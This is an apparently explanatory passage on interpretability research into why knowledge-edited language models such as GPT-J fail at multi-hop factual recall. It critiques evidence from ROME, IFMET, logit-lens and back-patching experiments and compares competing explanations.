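*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

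They explain this by proposing that the two questions use different layers. When the prompt names Spain, the model looks up the capital in early MLP layers at the country's name, where the edit takes effect. In the Picasso question, the model must first work out the country, then look up the capital in deeper MLP layers at the last token. Those layers still contain the old fact.

They tested this in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At the last token of two-hop questions, the logit lens showed the bridge entity peaking in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Reducing the bridge entity's logits at that token lowered the probability of the final answer, mainly when they changed layers 17 to 19. Reducing an unrelated word's logits had no clear effect.

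This suggests that GPT-J uses the bridge entity at the last token, but "Spain" and "Madrid" are also related words. Removing "Spain" from a hidden state may therefore weaken "Madrid" directly, and the control with an unrelated word can't rule this out.

The evidence for the role of the MLP layers is weaker still. In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed an MLP layer's output and then read the answer's probability from that same output. The model computes nothing between the change and the measurement, so the result can't show that the layer used "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid".

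After changing the early layers with a prompt that names Spain, Zhang and colleagues' repair, IFMET, also changes deeper layers, using a two-hop prompt that describes the country without naming it. They report that this significantly improves multi-hop accuracy. The improvement is consistent with the deeper layers holding a second copy of the fact, but Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

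The failed edits are also compatible with a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity. ROME's formula shows why. For any key k that reaches the edited layer, the new output is

Ŵk = Wk + s · (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

When the prompt names Spain, k is close to k\*, so s is close to 1 and the edit takes almost full effect. If the model has only inferred Spain from Picasso, k may be quite different. If s is 0.1, for example, the layer's output changes by a tenth of the intended amount, and the model will probably still answer "Madrid". So the edit could fail on the Picasso question even if both questions used the same layer and the same stored fact.

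A shortcut from Picasso to Madrid would produce the same failure. But shortcuts should cause failures whichever hop the edited fact is in, and Zhang and colleagues link the failure especially to facts in the second or a later hop. When the edited fact is in the first hop, the prompt names its subject, so the edit can work as intended.

### Comparing the explanations

There are three main explanations for why a model that knows two facts fails to combine them:

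| Explanation | What should help | Evidence that it isn't the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the bridge entity too late | Running earlier layers again | Two invented facts fail even when about half should be in the right order by chance |
| The upper layers lack the second fact | Practising that fact as a second hop | Giving the upper layers every fact didn't help when both facts were reserved |
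| The lookup doesn't recognise the bridge entity | Making inferred entities resemble named ones | Back-patching works in some pretrained models without any such training |

Lateness and a missing second fact are closely related explanations, because a late bridge entity is only a problem if no later layer can look up the second fact. But they predict different effects of training. If lateness were the only problem, a fact's chance of working as a second hop would depend on where the model stores it, not on whether training had ever used it in that position. In the small models, using facts as second hops during training raised the success rate from almost 0% to 100%.

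If models fail because of a mismatch in representation, where early layers store the fact but can't use late hidden states, then copying a late hidden state into an early layer should fail too. Biran and colleagues tried this, calling it back-patching, and it often worked. The early layers of pretrained models can therefore apparently make some use of late hidden states. But the criterion for success was lenient, and the patched state may also work for reasons unrelated to the bridge entity.

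The Llama experiment with forced layer order suggests the opposite. The researchers trained the second fact into later layers than the first, and the model still failed to combine them. The later layers had learned to find the city from a prompt that names Hay, not from a hidden state that the model derives from Russ, and this mismatch would explain the failure.

Looping should help with all three problems, so we can't infer from an improvement which one caused the failures. If GPT-6 Astra reuses layers, as one report claims, its long chains could likewise come from having more time, from access to the same facts on each pass, or from more consistent representations.

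### From small models to pretrained ones

The small models learned under very unusual conditions. Their facts were random, so no fact helped to predict another, and each entity was usually a single token. Wang and colleagues also tried two-token names, which delayed generalisation but didn't prevent it. In the August 2026 study, the standard model trained for 3.5 million steps, with 4,096 examples per step, on a dataset of about 314,000 examples. It therefore trained on each example roughly 46,000 times, far more often than a language model trains on an ordinary sentence.

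Pretrained models may also acquire second copies of facts without being taught to combine them. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, some facts can be recovered through more than one set of layers. A fact that occurs in many contexts could end up in both early and late layers, and a model could then use it as a second hop even if it had rarely done so in training. This could be why newer models can answer some of Greenblatt's questions, which combine facts that people almost never connect.

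The failure with two invented facts is probably weaker evidence about pretrained models than it first seems. The fine-tuning data for the 450 training couples contained one two-hop question for every two single facts, so the ratio φ was 0.5. Wang and colleagues needed extended training even at φ = 7.2. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* acknowledges that such a low ratio may not do enough to make a model learn to combine facts, and adds that nobody knows whether the ratio in pretraining data is better.

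The ratio could also vary between kinds of facts. If facts about countries appear as second hops in training text more often than facts about years, this would help explain why Yang and colleagues found such a large gap between countries and years as bridge entities. Researchers could test this on a model with public training data by counting how often each fact occurs as a second hop and checking whether this predicts success better than how often the fact occurs at all.
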